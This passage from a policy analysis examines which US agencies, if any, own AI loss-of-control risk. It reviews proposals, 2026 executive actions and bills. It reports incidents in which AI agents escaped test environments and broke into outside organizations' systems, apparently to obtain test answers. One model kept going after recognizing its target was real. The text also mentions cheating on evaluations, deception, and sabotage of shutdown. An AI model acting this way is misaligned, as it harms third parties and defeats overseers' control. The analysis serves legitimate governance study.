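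*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (AGORA, 2025) required the secretary of defense to set up the committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and its members include the services' second-ranking officers and the department's comptroller. It must meet at least every three months to forecast the path toward artificial general intelligence, which the law does not define. According to Lawfare, the term commonly means AI that could automate most jobs requiring human thought.

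The committee's strategy must assess whether people could override an AI system "through technical, policy, or other operational controls", and how relying on AI might affect commanders. Both questions are about loss of control, and high-ranking officers must answer them in a report to Congress due by January 31, 2027, with a public version. But the questions concern the Pentagon's own systems and those of adversaries. An AI system that escaped from a company in California would fall outside the committee's main duties. The arrangement ends on December 31, 2027.

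### Planning for the emergency itself

In the second half of 2025, researchers at three organizations published proposals for preparing for a loss-of-control emergency. The RAND study by Somani and colleagues came out a week after the Action Plan and divided the response into three stages, which were detecting the emergency, escalating it to the right people, and containing it. For detection, governments depend largely on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. A model may also behave differently when tested, and anyone can modify an openly released model without being monitored.

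The study's main proposals for governments are a shared definition with criteria for detection, better tracking of computing resources, and channels for employees of AI companies to report concerns. It also recommends that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents, and that companies rehearse their escalation procedures and prepare ways to contain a system quickly. Because the recommendations are for governments in general, they don't specify which American department would receive a report. A skeptic could also object that the warning signs behind the study, such as deception and self-preservation, come mostly from experiments. RAND's own 2024 assessment for Homeland Security had advised waiting for adequate evidence before drawing up plans.

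Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, criticizes the field for still focusing almost entirely on prevention. He distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second kind, he recommends investing in resilience beforehand to limit what an AI system could attack. This category resembles Strict loss of control in the Apollo report.

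RAND also rehearsed AI crises with officials, using its "Day After" method. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which fifteen to twenty senior officials at a time played Cabinet members facing a simulated emergency. RAND Europe developed the exercises with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. Exercises like these can expose confusion about who decides what, but they can't show how a real AI system would behave, because the organizers decide what the simulated AI does.

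At Apollo Research, Stix and colleagues avoided the question of which abilities make a model dangerous, since nobody could answer it well. Their method concentrates on circumstances that people can control:

- the deployment context, meaning what the AI system is for and where it runs;
- its affordances, the tools and connections through which it could act;
- its permissions, the actions that people have authorized it to take.

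An AI agent that schedules cranes at a port, for example, needs to read the shipping timetable and change the crane schedule. It doesn't need to create user accounts or alter the port's security settings, so under this approach the operator would withhold both permissions. The operator would also check whether a fault in the crane schedule could spread to other systems, and guard against an advanced agent persuading an employee to give it more access.

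They then argue that as companies give AI more access, society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability" in which misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend) or a malfunction could trigger a loss of control. Even a complete solution to misalignment would not rule out malfunctions, so they think society is highly likely to face a threat of this kind at some point. They recommend permanent precautions, including testing, monitoring, limits on where companies may use AI, and emergency plans that are easy to put into effect.

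The argument is plausible, but Stix and colleagues give no dates and decline to estimate either the overall risk or the likelihood of particular scenarios. Tight permissions also make agents less useful. Companies give agents broad access for this reason, and Stix and colleagues expect competition to push them in that direction. Under this method, existing regulators could divide the responsibility without a new agency, with hospital regulators setting limits for AI in hospitals and port authorities for AI in ports. That might work well for prevention, but no regulator of a single industry could lead the response to a system that spread across several.

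The clearest American answer to who should lead came in November in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organization. The report reviews the government's preparedness, compares it with what the Action Plan would add, and lists the gaps. It found that AI companies' voluntary information sharing already faced hurdles and would probably be insufficient as companies had more to lose by being open. Its concerns include loss of control, automated cyberattacks and biological risks.

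They recommended making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks across the government, with enough money to do the job. The White House science office would prepare a plan for compulsory information sharing and testing in case the voluntary system failed. A working group under that office and the National Security Council would coordinate policy and report regularly to Congress. They also wanted officials and companies to rehearse emergencies together and review each incident. They answered the objection that all this rests on speculation by arguing that safeguards take time to develop, and that a disaster could set back the whole industry as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power.

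Their plan has two weaknesses familiar from the history of biodefense. A center with a $10 million limit would lead departments with budgets thousands of times larger, and even a committee of Cabinet members had struggled to move money between departments for biological threats. The plan also puts a working group beside the lead agency, which could raise again Chris Currie's question about who is in charge, and a White House working group can disappear as quickly as the pandemic office did.

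Naming CAISI as the lead would not by itself put autonomy back on its list of risks. A director who followed Lutnick's statement could coordinate the whole government's work on biosecurity and cyberattacks without testing whether an American model resists being shut down.

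## 2026: who responded when AI agents broke out of test environments

Between July 21 and August 5, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and entered other organizations' computer systems. No law or presidential order specified what a federal agency should do in such a case. Officials relied on a cybersecurity order from June, a voluntary accord, a new task force and an old consumer-protection law, while members of Congress wrote letters and bills.

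### What the companies disclosed

In the first case, several OpenAI models, including an unreleased prototype, got out of a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) believes they were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion.

Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had entered the systems of one of three real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest cases to April. Two of the organizations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them in late July, and the company was still trying to reach the third.

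Meta blamed its case on an error by Irregular, an outside testing company, according to Reuters (2026). Anthropic's three incidents also involved Irregular's test environment. On the day of Meta's announcement, OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed further escapes (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*).

These events were serious, but they fall short of loss of control as defined at the start. People could stop the agents once they knew about them, and nothing in the companies' accounts suggests damage near $1.4 billion, the threshold above which Stix and colleagues class an event as worse than a Deviation. It is less reassuring that, for up to three months, nobody at Anthropic knew its models had been inside other people's systems.

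The companies also disagreed about the kind of failure involved. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told its models that they were in a simulation, and it saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal. But the oldest of its three models kept going after recognizing that the target was real, while the newest stopped. OpenAI listed stronger alignment among the lessons of its own case, along with better monitoring and protection during tests.

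The six runs amount to about one in every 23,500. If that rate held elsewhere, an official who ran 1,000 similar tests would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing at least one such case. The estimate is crude because the incidents depended on mistakes in particular test environments. It still suggests that occasional government testing before a release would probably miss behavior this rare, and that officials would need access to the companies' records.

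Private organizations did most of the investigating outside the companies. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and arranged for two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. Anthropic was also in talks with METR. Neither company mentioned a US agency in its account, though either may have briefed officials privately. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had publicly disclosed what happened, so Anthropic's cases might otherwise still be unknown.

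### A cybersecurity order signed in June

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. The concern then was that people would use AI models to hack. In April Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was too good at finding security weaknesses to release publicly.

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the AI executive order on May 21 in front of technology executives, but he canceled the event. He told reporters he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Newsday. The earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with a model before its release. The final order allows up to 30 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

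The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the main jobs to agencies that work on computer security:

- The director of the NSA decides which systems count as a "covered frontier model", using a classified benchmark of how well they can carry out cyberattacks. The director has to consult the White House cyber and science offices and CISA, but the order does not list the Commerce Department for this decision.
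- The Treasury forms a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It will coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs.
- CISA issues binding instructions to civilian agencies and helps states and organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools.
- The attorney general gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

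Treasury, the Pentagon through the NSA, and Homeland Security through CISA also share the lead on a voluntary system for examining covered models before release. Commerce, which was the main contact for such tests under Biden's 2024 memorandum, is one of the offices the three departments consult under Trump's order.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists nine tasks in the White House order. All of them concern cybersecurity, and none addresses loss of control or biology. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not meet the order's threshold. The order differs from the older pattern, in which biological misuse had its own deadlines and reports and loss of control had none.

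The order also provided no money, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically asked Congress to fund the clearinghouse in fiscal 2027. The research service warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks.

### How the order fits the July incidents

Even if every company had followed the order from the start, the main review of OpenAI's unreleased prototype might never have happened. The government's 30 days begin when a developer plans to release a model to "other trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies, but the prototype was for internal research and OpenAI never meant to release it to the public. A developer may ask officials earlier whether a model under development qualifies, though it doesn't have to. Wasil and colleagues described the same weakness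 in 2024, when they imagined trouble starting inside a company before any release.

The benchmark also measures ability, so it could show that a model can break into a company's network but not whether the model stops when it discovers that the network is real. Anthropic's three models differed in whether they stopped.

The instruction to prosecutors also fits these cases poorly. It directs the attorney general to use the laws against identity fraud, wire fraud and computer intrusion. The main offenses under the intrusion law require intent, and no person had decided to attack Hugging Face or the other victims. Prosecutors would need evidence that someone at the company knew what was happening and let it continue.

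Other parts of the order would help a great deal, because well-maintained hospital computers are harder to break into, whether the intruder is a criminal, a foreign spy or an AI agent that has left its test environment. Gruetzemacher likewise advises limiting what an AI system could attack, and CISA's work with hospitals and utilities is the closest federal policy comes to that.

### The August framework

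The order gave agencies until August 1 to set up the benchmark and the voluntary system. The government did not publish a framework. On August 5, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was developing safety measures with companies in secret and that lawmakers had attacked the strategy as "ad-hoc".

Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense because a public list would help hackers and let developers train their models to pass. But the rules for taking part could still be public. Gold found that people inside the AI companies were still confused about which models the government would review. A White House official said only that work with industry on the framework was continuing.

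An agreement to share a model doesn't by itself require a company to report an accident with it. The terms are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether they include such a duty.

### The Commerce center loses its voice

The Commerce center played little part for much of 2026. On May 5 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI for early access to their models, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. A few days later it deleted the announcement. Sources told Gold that the White House had asked for the deletion because the agreements would conflict with the order Trump was about to sign. The White House also told the center to stop communicating with the public and stay out of meetings with other agencies.

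Some officials wanted the NSA to take over the testing because it already worked with the center and had long experience with secret information. Others replied that only the center had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would make it hard to work with companies. There was also talk of moving the center to another department or into the White House.

The administration hired a director for the center in April and fired the person within days, according to ABC News. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director. In August, members of Congress began to ask why the center had stopped publishing reports on the safety of AI systems. Representative Ro Khanna wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick about the lack of a permanent director.

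By November the center's officials were reporting informally to an office of the White House, two former officials told ABC News. Critics feared that the White House would soften findings to suit the AI industry. Others thought that being close to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could be right. The center, with its $10 million limit, has little influence to lose, but companies and other governments are less likely to trust its test results if they think politicians have edited them.

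NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the page with the center's current mission, keeps the narrower list of risks from June 2025. The revision changed "AI" to "SI", for super intelligence, but did not add loss of control, the risk that the summer's news had made most prominent. The center could still work on loss of control. Its research on agents that cheat in evaluations is directly relevant to OpenAI's case, in which models went to great lengths to cheat on one.

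### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29 Trump brought the heads of the leading AI companies to the White House and announced a voluntary accord. ABC News quoted him asking them for "tremendous self-policing", but the administration did not explain how it would check whether they kept their promises. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president had praised working with the companies rather than regulating them. The executive order of the same day concerned language, directing the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

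An accord like this depends on the companies' goodwill, which had just helped somewhat, since they had disclosed the July incidents themselves. But it gives the government no remedy if a company finds the next incident too embarrassing to disclose.

Five days later, on October 4, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its job is to coordinate federal efforts and consult companies, consumers, religious organizations and others.

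Trump did not say what powers the Force would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Clayton can still be useful as a coordinator, because his office oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and he is well placed to learn that a foreign government has stolen a model or lost control of one. He is much less equipped to handle an American company's accident, because none of the four named members comes from Commerce, which has the testing center, or from Homeland Security, which has CISA.

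The Force's role may grow. In November the White House said that Trump had formally established it and had asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on the risks of AI. That report could be the first broad official study of those risks since RAND's 2024 assessment for Homeland Security. It may or may not cover loss of control, depending on what the council chooses to examine.

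### Investigators using other laws

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, can demand documents and testimony, a power the Force lacks. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted records on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the commission was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies.

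A consumer-protection case depends on how a company treated its customers. If a developer had told customers that it tested its models in sealed environments, and the environments were not sealed, the commission might call that deceptive. It could obtain an order that changes the company's practices, which gives it real influence over safety. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could affect how it designs its models. But the victims in July were other organizations, not necessarily customers, and a company that had promised nothing would be harder to pursue. The commission also acts after the harm and has no engineers on call to contain an AI system.

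Ferguson's place on the Force complicates the inquiry because he leads an investigation of two companies whose cooperation the White House wants for its accord. Holding both roles might help the government take a consistent position, or it might make either job harder to do well.

The European Commission has the most direct legal power of any body that responded. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine the companies behind them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. In October The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month, according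 to Reuters.

The EU's code of practice names loss of control, so European officials can cite it when they ask about that risk. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research, and that testing an unreleased model counts as research. If they are right, a regulator with strong powers over models on the market could have little authority over testing, the stage at which these agents escaped.

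### The power to stop a model

The Commerce Department took the strongest step of any US agency in 2026, before the July disclosures. After Anthropic announced Mythos, the department used export controls to make the company withdraw the model and its public version, Fable, because officials worried that users could get around the models' internal restrictions. In the same period, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its most capable model to partners that officials had approved. Both companies objected, but they settled the disputes with officials and the models reached the wider public, according to Gold.

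The episode showed that the government could take a commercial model off the market without a new law. Bullock and colleagues had looked for existing powers of this kind in 2024. An export ban restricts who can use a model, but the danger in July came from models that their developers were running themselves. An order to stop running a model inside the company would need a different legal basis, and some office would have to decide when to seek that order.

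Three days after the cybersecurity order, Trump signed a separate memorandum on AI in national security. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes one aim as making the government's own systems "robust, steerable, controllable". This is a sound rule for a weapon or an intelligence tool, but like Biden's earlier framework for federal AI, it does not cover a company's private test environment.

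### Bills in Congress

Individual members of Congress responded first. In August, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how Meta contained its models, how quickly it could notice abnormal behavior, and who could authorize testing with weaker safety restrictions (Blunt Rochester, 2026). A regulator would ask the same questions, but one senator's letter cannot compel Meta to answer them.

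The bill closest to the problem is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Large developers would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models when the secretary of homeland security orders it. They would also have to report certain events:

- ten or more deaths;
- $100 million in damage;
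- sabotage of a shutdown instruction;
- a model that hides its abilities or actions from monitoring;
- a loss-of-control scenario.

The sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger, but their reporting rule might not have covered it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that developers would have to report these events only when they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft was dated July 13, before anyone had publicly linked the break-in to OpenAI. A company and an official could disagree about whether the test ended when the agent entered someone else's network. Congress could settle this by limiting the exception to events that stay inside the test environment.

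Even with that gap, the bill would do more than the 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill to prepare for an emergency. It would name who gives the shutdown order and require companies to be able to carry it out. The shutdown power would not help if copies of a model were running on computers the developer did not control.

The other proposals deal mainly with testing and disclosure. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 was a discussion draft in July, and the Congressional Research Service says it covers transparency, risk assessment and security testing for frontier models. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations of certain models before release, though its title suggests that its main concern is discrimination. Representative Obernolte's bill would give the Commerce center a firmer legal basis and more money.

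In August, Brad Carson, who led a political group that supports AI safety, predicted major AI legislation within eight months. He said that nobody in Congress had treated the subject as an immediate priority six months earlier. More than 1,300 senior staff at technology companies had signed a letter asking the government for ways to slow AI development. By early December, Congress had still not passed a general law on AI safety.

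### Whether the cyber agencies own the risk

The table shows which of the six conditions for ownership each of the main US bodies meets for loss of control. Some of these judgments could change if classified or unpublished arrangements became public.

| Condition | Commerce center | NSA, CISA and Treasury | Super Intelligence Force | Federal Trade Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | No; its mission names other risks | Only for hacking ability and cyber defense | Only to coordinate AI policy | Only to protect consumers and competition |
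| Appropriated money | Up to $10 million for all its work | Yes for cybersecurity; the June order added none | None announced | Yes, for its general work |
| Staff and facilities | About 30 people | Yes, for cybersecurity | Officials with other full-time jobs | Lawyers and investigators |
| Accepted test methods | Early research | A classified benchmark of hacking ability | None announced | No |
| Response plan | No | Yes, for cyber incidents | None announced | No |
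| Congressional overseer | Yes, and members have begun to ask questions | Yes, for cybersecurity | None named; it reports to the president | Yes, for consumer protection |

The cyber agencies come closest to being responsible for loss-of-control risk, and there is a reasonable case that they already are in practice. An AI system that escapes will probably need to break into computers to do much damage, and these agencies know how to detect intruders, warn other potential victims and repair the systems. Every incident the companies disclosed that summer involved unauthorized access, so an official facing a new one would sensibly call CISA first.

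That would cover the victim's side of the emergency. On the developer's side, someone has to find out why the model acted as it did, decide whether other copies might do the same, and judge when the model is safe to run again. In July the companies did this themselves with help from nonprofits. Neither the NSA's benchmark nor CISA's directives deal with those decisions, and CISA lost staff in 2025. Some loss-of-control cases would involve no intrusion. An AI system with legitimate access to a company's accounts could do great harm by misusing its permissions, which is why Stix and colleagues focus on permissions.

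Another problem is the one Wilson described in agencies given unwelcome tasks. An agency built to stop hackers is likely to treat an AI escape as a hacking case. It may handle the hacking very well but pay little attention to a model that deceives its operators without breaking into anything.

### The defense of a shared approach

Administration officials reject the idea that one agency should be responsible. The White House cyber office, Commerce, Treasury and the Pentagon all help oversee AI, and officials told Gold that this suits a technology that affects so many industries. Supporters of this approach say AI changes too fast for fixed rules, which might be out of date within months. They also worry that slow approvals would help China.

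Parts of this argument are sound. The June order was only seven weeks old when the incidents showed that developers' own tests could be dangerous, so a detailed licensing law passed that spring might well have regulated the wrong stage. Banks and hospitals do need different help. Responsibility for biological threats has also never belonged to one agency, though auditors have complained about that for years.

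The comparison with biology also shows that agencies sharing a job need defined roles. HHS, Defense and Homeland Security quarreled over who should lead, but each had its own part of the work. In 2026 the agencies divided up work on models' hacking ability, software repairs, exports and consumer protection, but the administration assigned nobody to examine why a model had broken out of its test environment. A one-page presidential instruction could assign that task without sacrificing flexibility, since a later one could change the assignment.

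The shared approach also produced some contradictions. Early in the year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it would not remove restrictions on using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The White House was working closely with Anthropic while the government and the company fought over the label in court. A federal court ordered the label removed in the summer, but a related case continued.

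A company that discovered its model had been inside a utility's network would now have trouble deciding whom to tell. CISA can help the utility. For advice about the model, the company could try the NSA, the Commerce center, the White House cyber office or Clayton's Force, but no published order directs any of them to take the case.

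## Does the missing owner explain the imbalance?

Federal agencies have done more since 2023 about people using AI to make biological weapons than about AI systems escaping control. One explanation is that biological threats already had agencies to look after them and loss of control had none. The argument works as a chain:

1. An agency that Congress created for an older danger employs specialists, who recognize the AI version of it.
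2. Those specialists, or outside experts who work with them, bring the White House a specific proposal.
3. The people drafting an order give the task to that agency because it can deliver something by a deadline.
4. The agency does the work with its existing staff, laboratories and budget.
5. The results justify further tasks.

On this account, the chain never starts for loss of control because no agency employs the specialists.

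If the lack of a responsible agency explains the imbalance, nuclear and cyber risks should also have done well, because they had agencies too. An AI risk without an agency should have received little in both Britain and the United States. A risk should lose ground when its agency weakens. Officials who do take up loss of control should turn out to work at agencies with related missions and to treat it as a version of those missions.

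### Who wrote the tasks

The middle of the chain is the hardest part to check because few of the people who drafted the orders have described how they chose the tasks.

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, led the work on the 2023 AI order. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile from that autumn, describes the AI meetings he chaired three times a week with senior White House officials. At a cabinet meeting that summer, somebody asked ChatGPT to make a bioweapon, and it couldn't. Reed said the White House worried about homemade bioweapons but was "just as worried about what scammers can do".

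Outside researchers also contributed to the order. In a hostile letter to RAND (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Senator Ted Cruz cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" drafts, particularly for the section on safety and security. He also wrote that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to a Senate panel six weeks earlier. RAND's spokesperson said the organization had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

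The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, came to the White House on loan from CSET, the Georgetown research group. In an interview that AlterNet quotes, he said the administration had been "very alert" to biological risk and pointed to the order's long section on the subject.

So the people known to have shaped the order came from the White House staff and from research institutes, not mainly from the biodefense agencies. This weakens the second step of the chain. Nobody in these accounts says that the drafters left out loss of control because no agency could take responsibility for it. The table separates what is documented from what the argument adds.

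| Step | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | Four departments employed biodefense experts in 2022 | None |
| Proposals | Agencies had worked on DNA screening for years; RAND offered recommendations | Agency staff pressed for the biological tasks in 2023 |
| Drafting | Every task on weapons went to an existing office or group of agencies | Drafters would have added a task on loss of control if an agency had existed to take it |
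| Doing the work | Homeland Security wrote its report with the staff it had | The need for new money deterred similar work on loss of control |
| Further tasks | Four months after Homeland Security published its report, Biden gave the department a role in classified testing | The report helped it get that role |

### Was biology simply the better-evidenced risk?

Officials may have put more work into biological risks because there was more evidence for them. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told senators that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026, as Wasil and colleagues recount. The danger was also easy to show to officials, who did not need a theory of AI to be worried by it. TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* describes an app, built by a co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, that got popular models to give what looked like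 step-by-step instructions for making poliovirus and anthrax.

Loss of control had nothing as vivid. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described it as "hypothetical" and as requiring abilities well beyond those of existing AI systems. Even in October 2026, after the summer's escapes, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* found most components of loss of control only weakly plausible.

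A government also has a reason to test for weapons first. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that some risks, such as a model knowing classified information, are hard for anyone outside government to measure. A small office might sensibly leave tests for deception, which don't require classified information, to companies and nonprofits.

AI companies' safety policies are generally more developed for weapons and cyberattacks than for loss of control, even though the companies, unlike the federal government, did not start with biodefense departments. This suggests that the way Congress organized the government is not the only reason weapons get more attention.

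But the evidence on AI and biology was weak in 2023 too. Experts who contributed to the Federation of American Scientists' *Bio x AI*, a set of policy proposals, disagreed about how much risk came from AI models trained on biological data. The government responded to that uncertainty by commissioning studies under an executive order that commissioned none on loss of control. Studies produce evidence, so part of biology's lead in evidence by 2025 was a result of the earlier imbalance and can't also be counted as its cause.

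### A disputed and embarrassing subject

The 2025 international report described expert opinion on loss of control as ranging from "implausible" to "likely to occur", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still found wide disagreement. Officials could cite this disagreement when they wanted to distance themselves from warnings about the risk. When asked about the Gladstone report, which it had paid for, the State Department told The Washington Times (2024) that there were "differing views in the AI community on the nature and urgency of risk".

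An official who took up the subject also risked ridicule. In POLITICO's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, called the focus on cataclysmic risk "speculative science fiction." The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* singled out Paul Christiano, the AI Safety Institute's head of safety, for putting the chance of "doom" at 50 percent once AI reaches human level.

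The beliefs of the people in charge probably mattered more than ridicule. In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, a 2025 interview, Buchanan told Ezra Klein of The New York Times that Biden's team was laying a foundation for something that "was not going to arrive during our time in office". Dean Ball, the lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent, but "rogue AI" is not his main concern, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him. His larger worries include unplanned social outcomes and an erosion of control. An early 2025 issue of Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, argued for the AI Safety Institute partly by quoting OpenAI's warning that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. The plan he wrote later that year included evaluations for biology and a research program for control.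 One would expect that from someone with these views, whether or not an agency for loss of control existed.

Embarrassment is a weaker explanation for the 2023 order, because its drafters were willing to mention loss of control in a legal definition. The subject also became more respectable later, and still no agency was made responsible for it. Stix and colleagues list California's Senate Bill 53 and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill among the legal frameworks that address it, but in the same year Commerce dropped autonomy from its list of risks.

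### Money from companies and foundations

According to POLITICO, the foundation Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May to study biosecurity. It also launched a program that paid the salaries of fellows working on AI or biosecurity in Congress and federal departments. CSET, where Buchanan had worked, got nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy. In September 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND testified to senators about existential risks from AI, especially biological ones. Senator Mitt Romney said such testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Seven months later he helped release the Senate framework that left out loss of control.

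This shows how biology could get a president's attention without help from HHS. It does not explain why loss of control was left behind, because the same foundation funded work on both and had long been most interested in AI as a threat to human survival. If donors had chosen the contents of the order, it would have assigned several tasks on loss of control. It seems more likely that their grantees offered both subjects and the government took up the one an existing agency could handle. That would fit the missing-owner argument, though biology may also have been an easier case to make.

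Companies may have had their own motive for talking about terrorists rather than loss of control. A warning about loss of control implies that the product may be unsafe even when everyone using it is honest, while a warning about terrorists attributes the danger to the customer. But this is speculation, and OpenAI and Anthropic did publish tests for deception and autonomy when the US government published none.

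### Old agreement about weapons of mass destruction

Both parties already wanted to keep such weapons away from terrorists, so a president could act on AI and biology without first having to persuade them. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, compared AI to nuclear and space technology when he presented the 2024 memorandum. Officials told CSIS that early Cold War strategy papers on those technologies had directly inspired the memorandum. The bipartisan agreement outlasted Biden's presidency. Trump revoked the 2023 order but renewed its link between federal research money and DNA screening, and the Center for Health Security counts the screening provision in the 2025 Action Plan as one of its own main recommendations.

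Agreement about the danger is the hardest rival explanation to separate from the missing owner, because that agreement created the agencies. After the anthrax letters, Congress passed laws and built laboratories because nearly everyone feared a biological attack. In 2023 the fear and the laboratories both had influence in the same direction, so biology alone can't show which had more. A risk with neither widespread fear nor existing laboratories would be a better test.

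AI-generated content is close to a clean test of this explanation. No federal agency had legal responsibility for fake images, and they are not weapons of mass destruction, yet the 2023 order contains four tasks on labeling and detecting them. Reed told Fortune (2023) that Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog and had heard that three seconds of audio were enough to clone a voice. This led the president to make labeling a priority. The test is imperfect because the Federal Trade Commission already pursued scams. Still, it shows that a president who cared about a subject could get it into the order without an agency already responsible for it, and Biden could have done the same for loss of control.

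### Nuclear risk: a strong agency and a weaker AI threat

The Energy Department has clearer responsibility for nuclear risk than any department has for biological risk. The 2024 memorandum assigned the department's nuclear security agency its own classified tests, on a tighter schedule than tests for any other risk, but required three departments to share the planning for chemical and biological tests.

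The AI threat did not justify putting nuclear testing ahead of biological testing. Callahan, the head of Homeland Security's weapons office, had found AI-assisted work further along in chemistry and biology than in the nuclear field. This mismatch is the best American support for the argument that agencies matter.

The missing-owner explanation needs two qualifications. First, the law restricts nuclear secrets, so only the government could run a full test, and that alone might explain why the Department of Energy moved early. Second, the 2023 order gave biology six tasks of its own but addressed nuclear risk in tasks that also covered other weapons. A strong agency seems to have brought clear responsibility for nuclear risk, but not a long list of instructions.

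### Two alarms in 2026

Having an agency evidently doesn't decide when a risk gets attention. Cyber risk had agencies throughout, yet it did not dominate federal AI policy until June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* describes CISA as the lead agency for AI-enabled cyber threats to critical infrastructure, and the NSA had its own testing role. By June 2026 CISA was smaller than it had been in 2024, but the technology had changed with the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos in April.

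Whether an agency is responsible for a risk may determine how quickly attention to it leads to assignments. Trump signed the June order within about two months of the Mythos announcement. After OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that a model had escaped its test environment, more than four months passed without an order telling any agency to find out why. The same president and largely the same advisers faced both events, so this is about as close to a controlled comparison as can be found in Washington.

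Differences between the two cases could also explain some of the delay. Mythos threatened banks and hospitals immediately, while the July intrusions did little known damage. Officials may also have thought the June order already covered the intrusions.

What happened to biology in 2026 fits the prediction about weakened agencies. The June order did not mention biology, and three former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that at times nobody at the White House had been working solely on biosecurity. But the staff cuts may not have caused the omission, since an administration that cared less about biology might have both cut the staff and left biology out of the order. Buchanan advised his successors to treat the new models as "generally capable models" and not as cyber models, since they can do expert work in biology too.

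### Britain built an owner

Britain is the hardest case for the argument. In early 2023 it, like the United States, had agencies for biological weapons but none for AI systems that escape control. By November it had an institute whose founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, reports some experts' fear that humanity could lose control of advanced AI, "with potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences".

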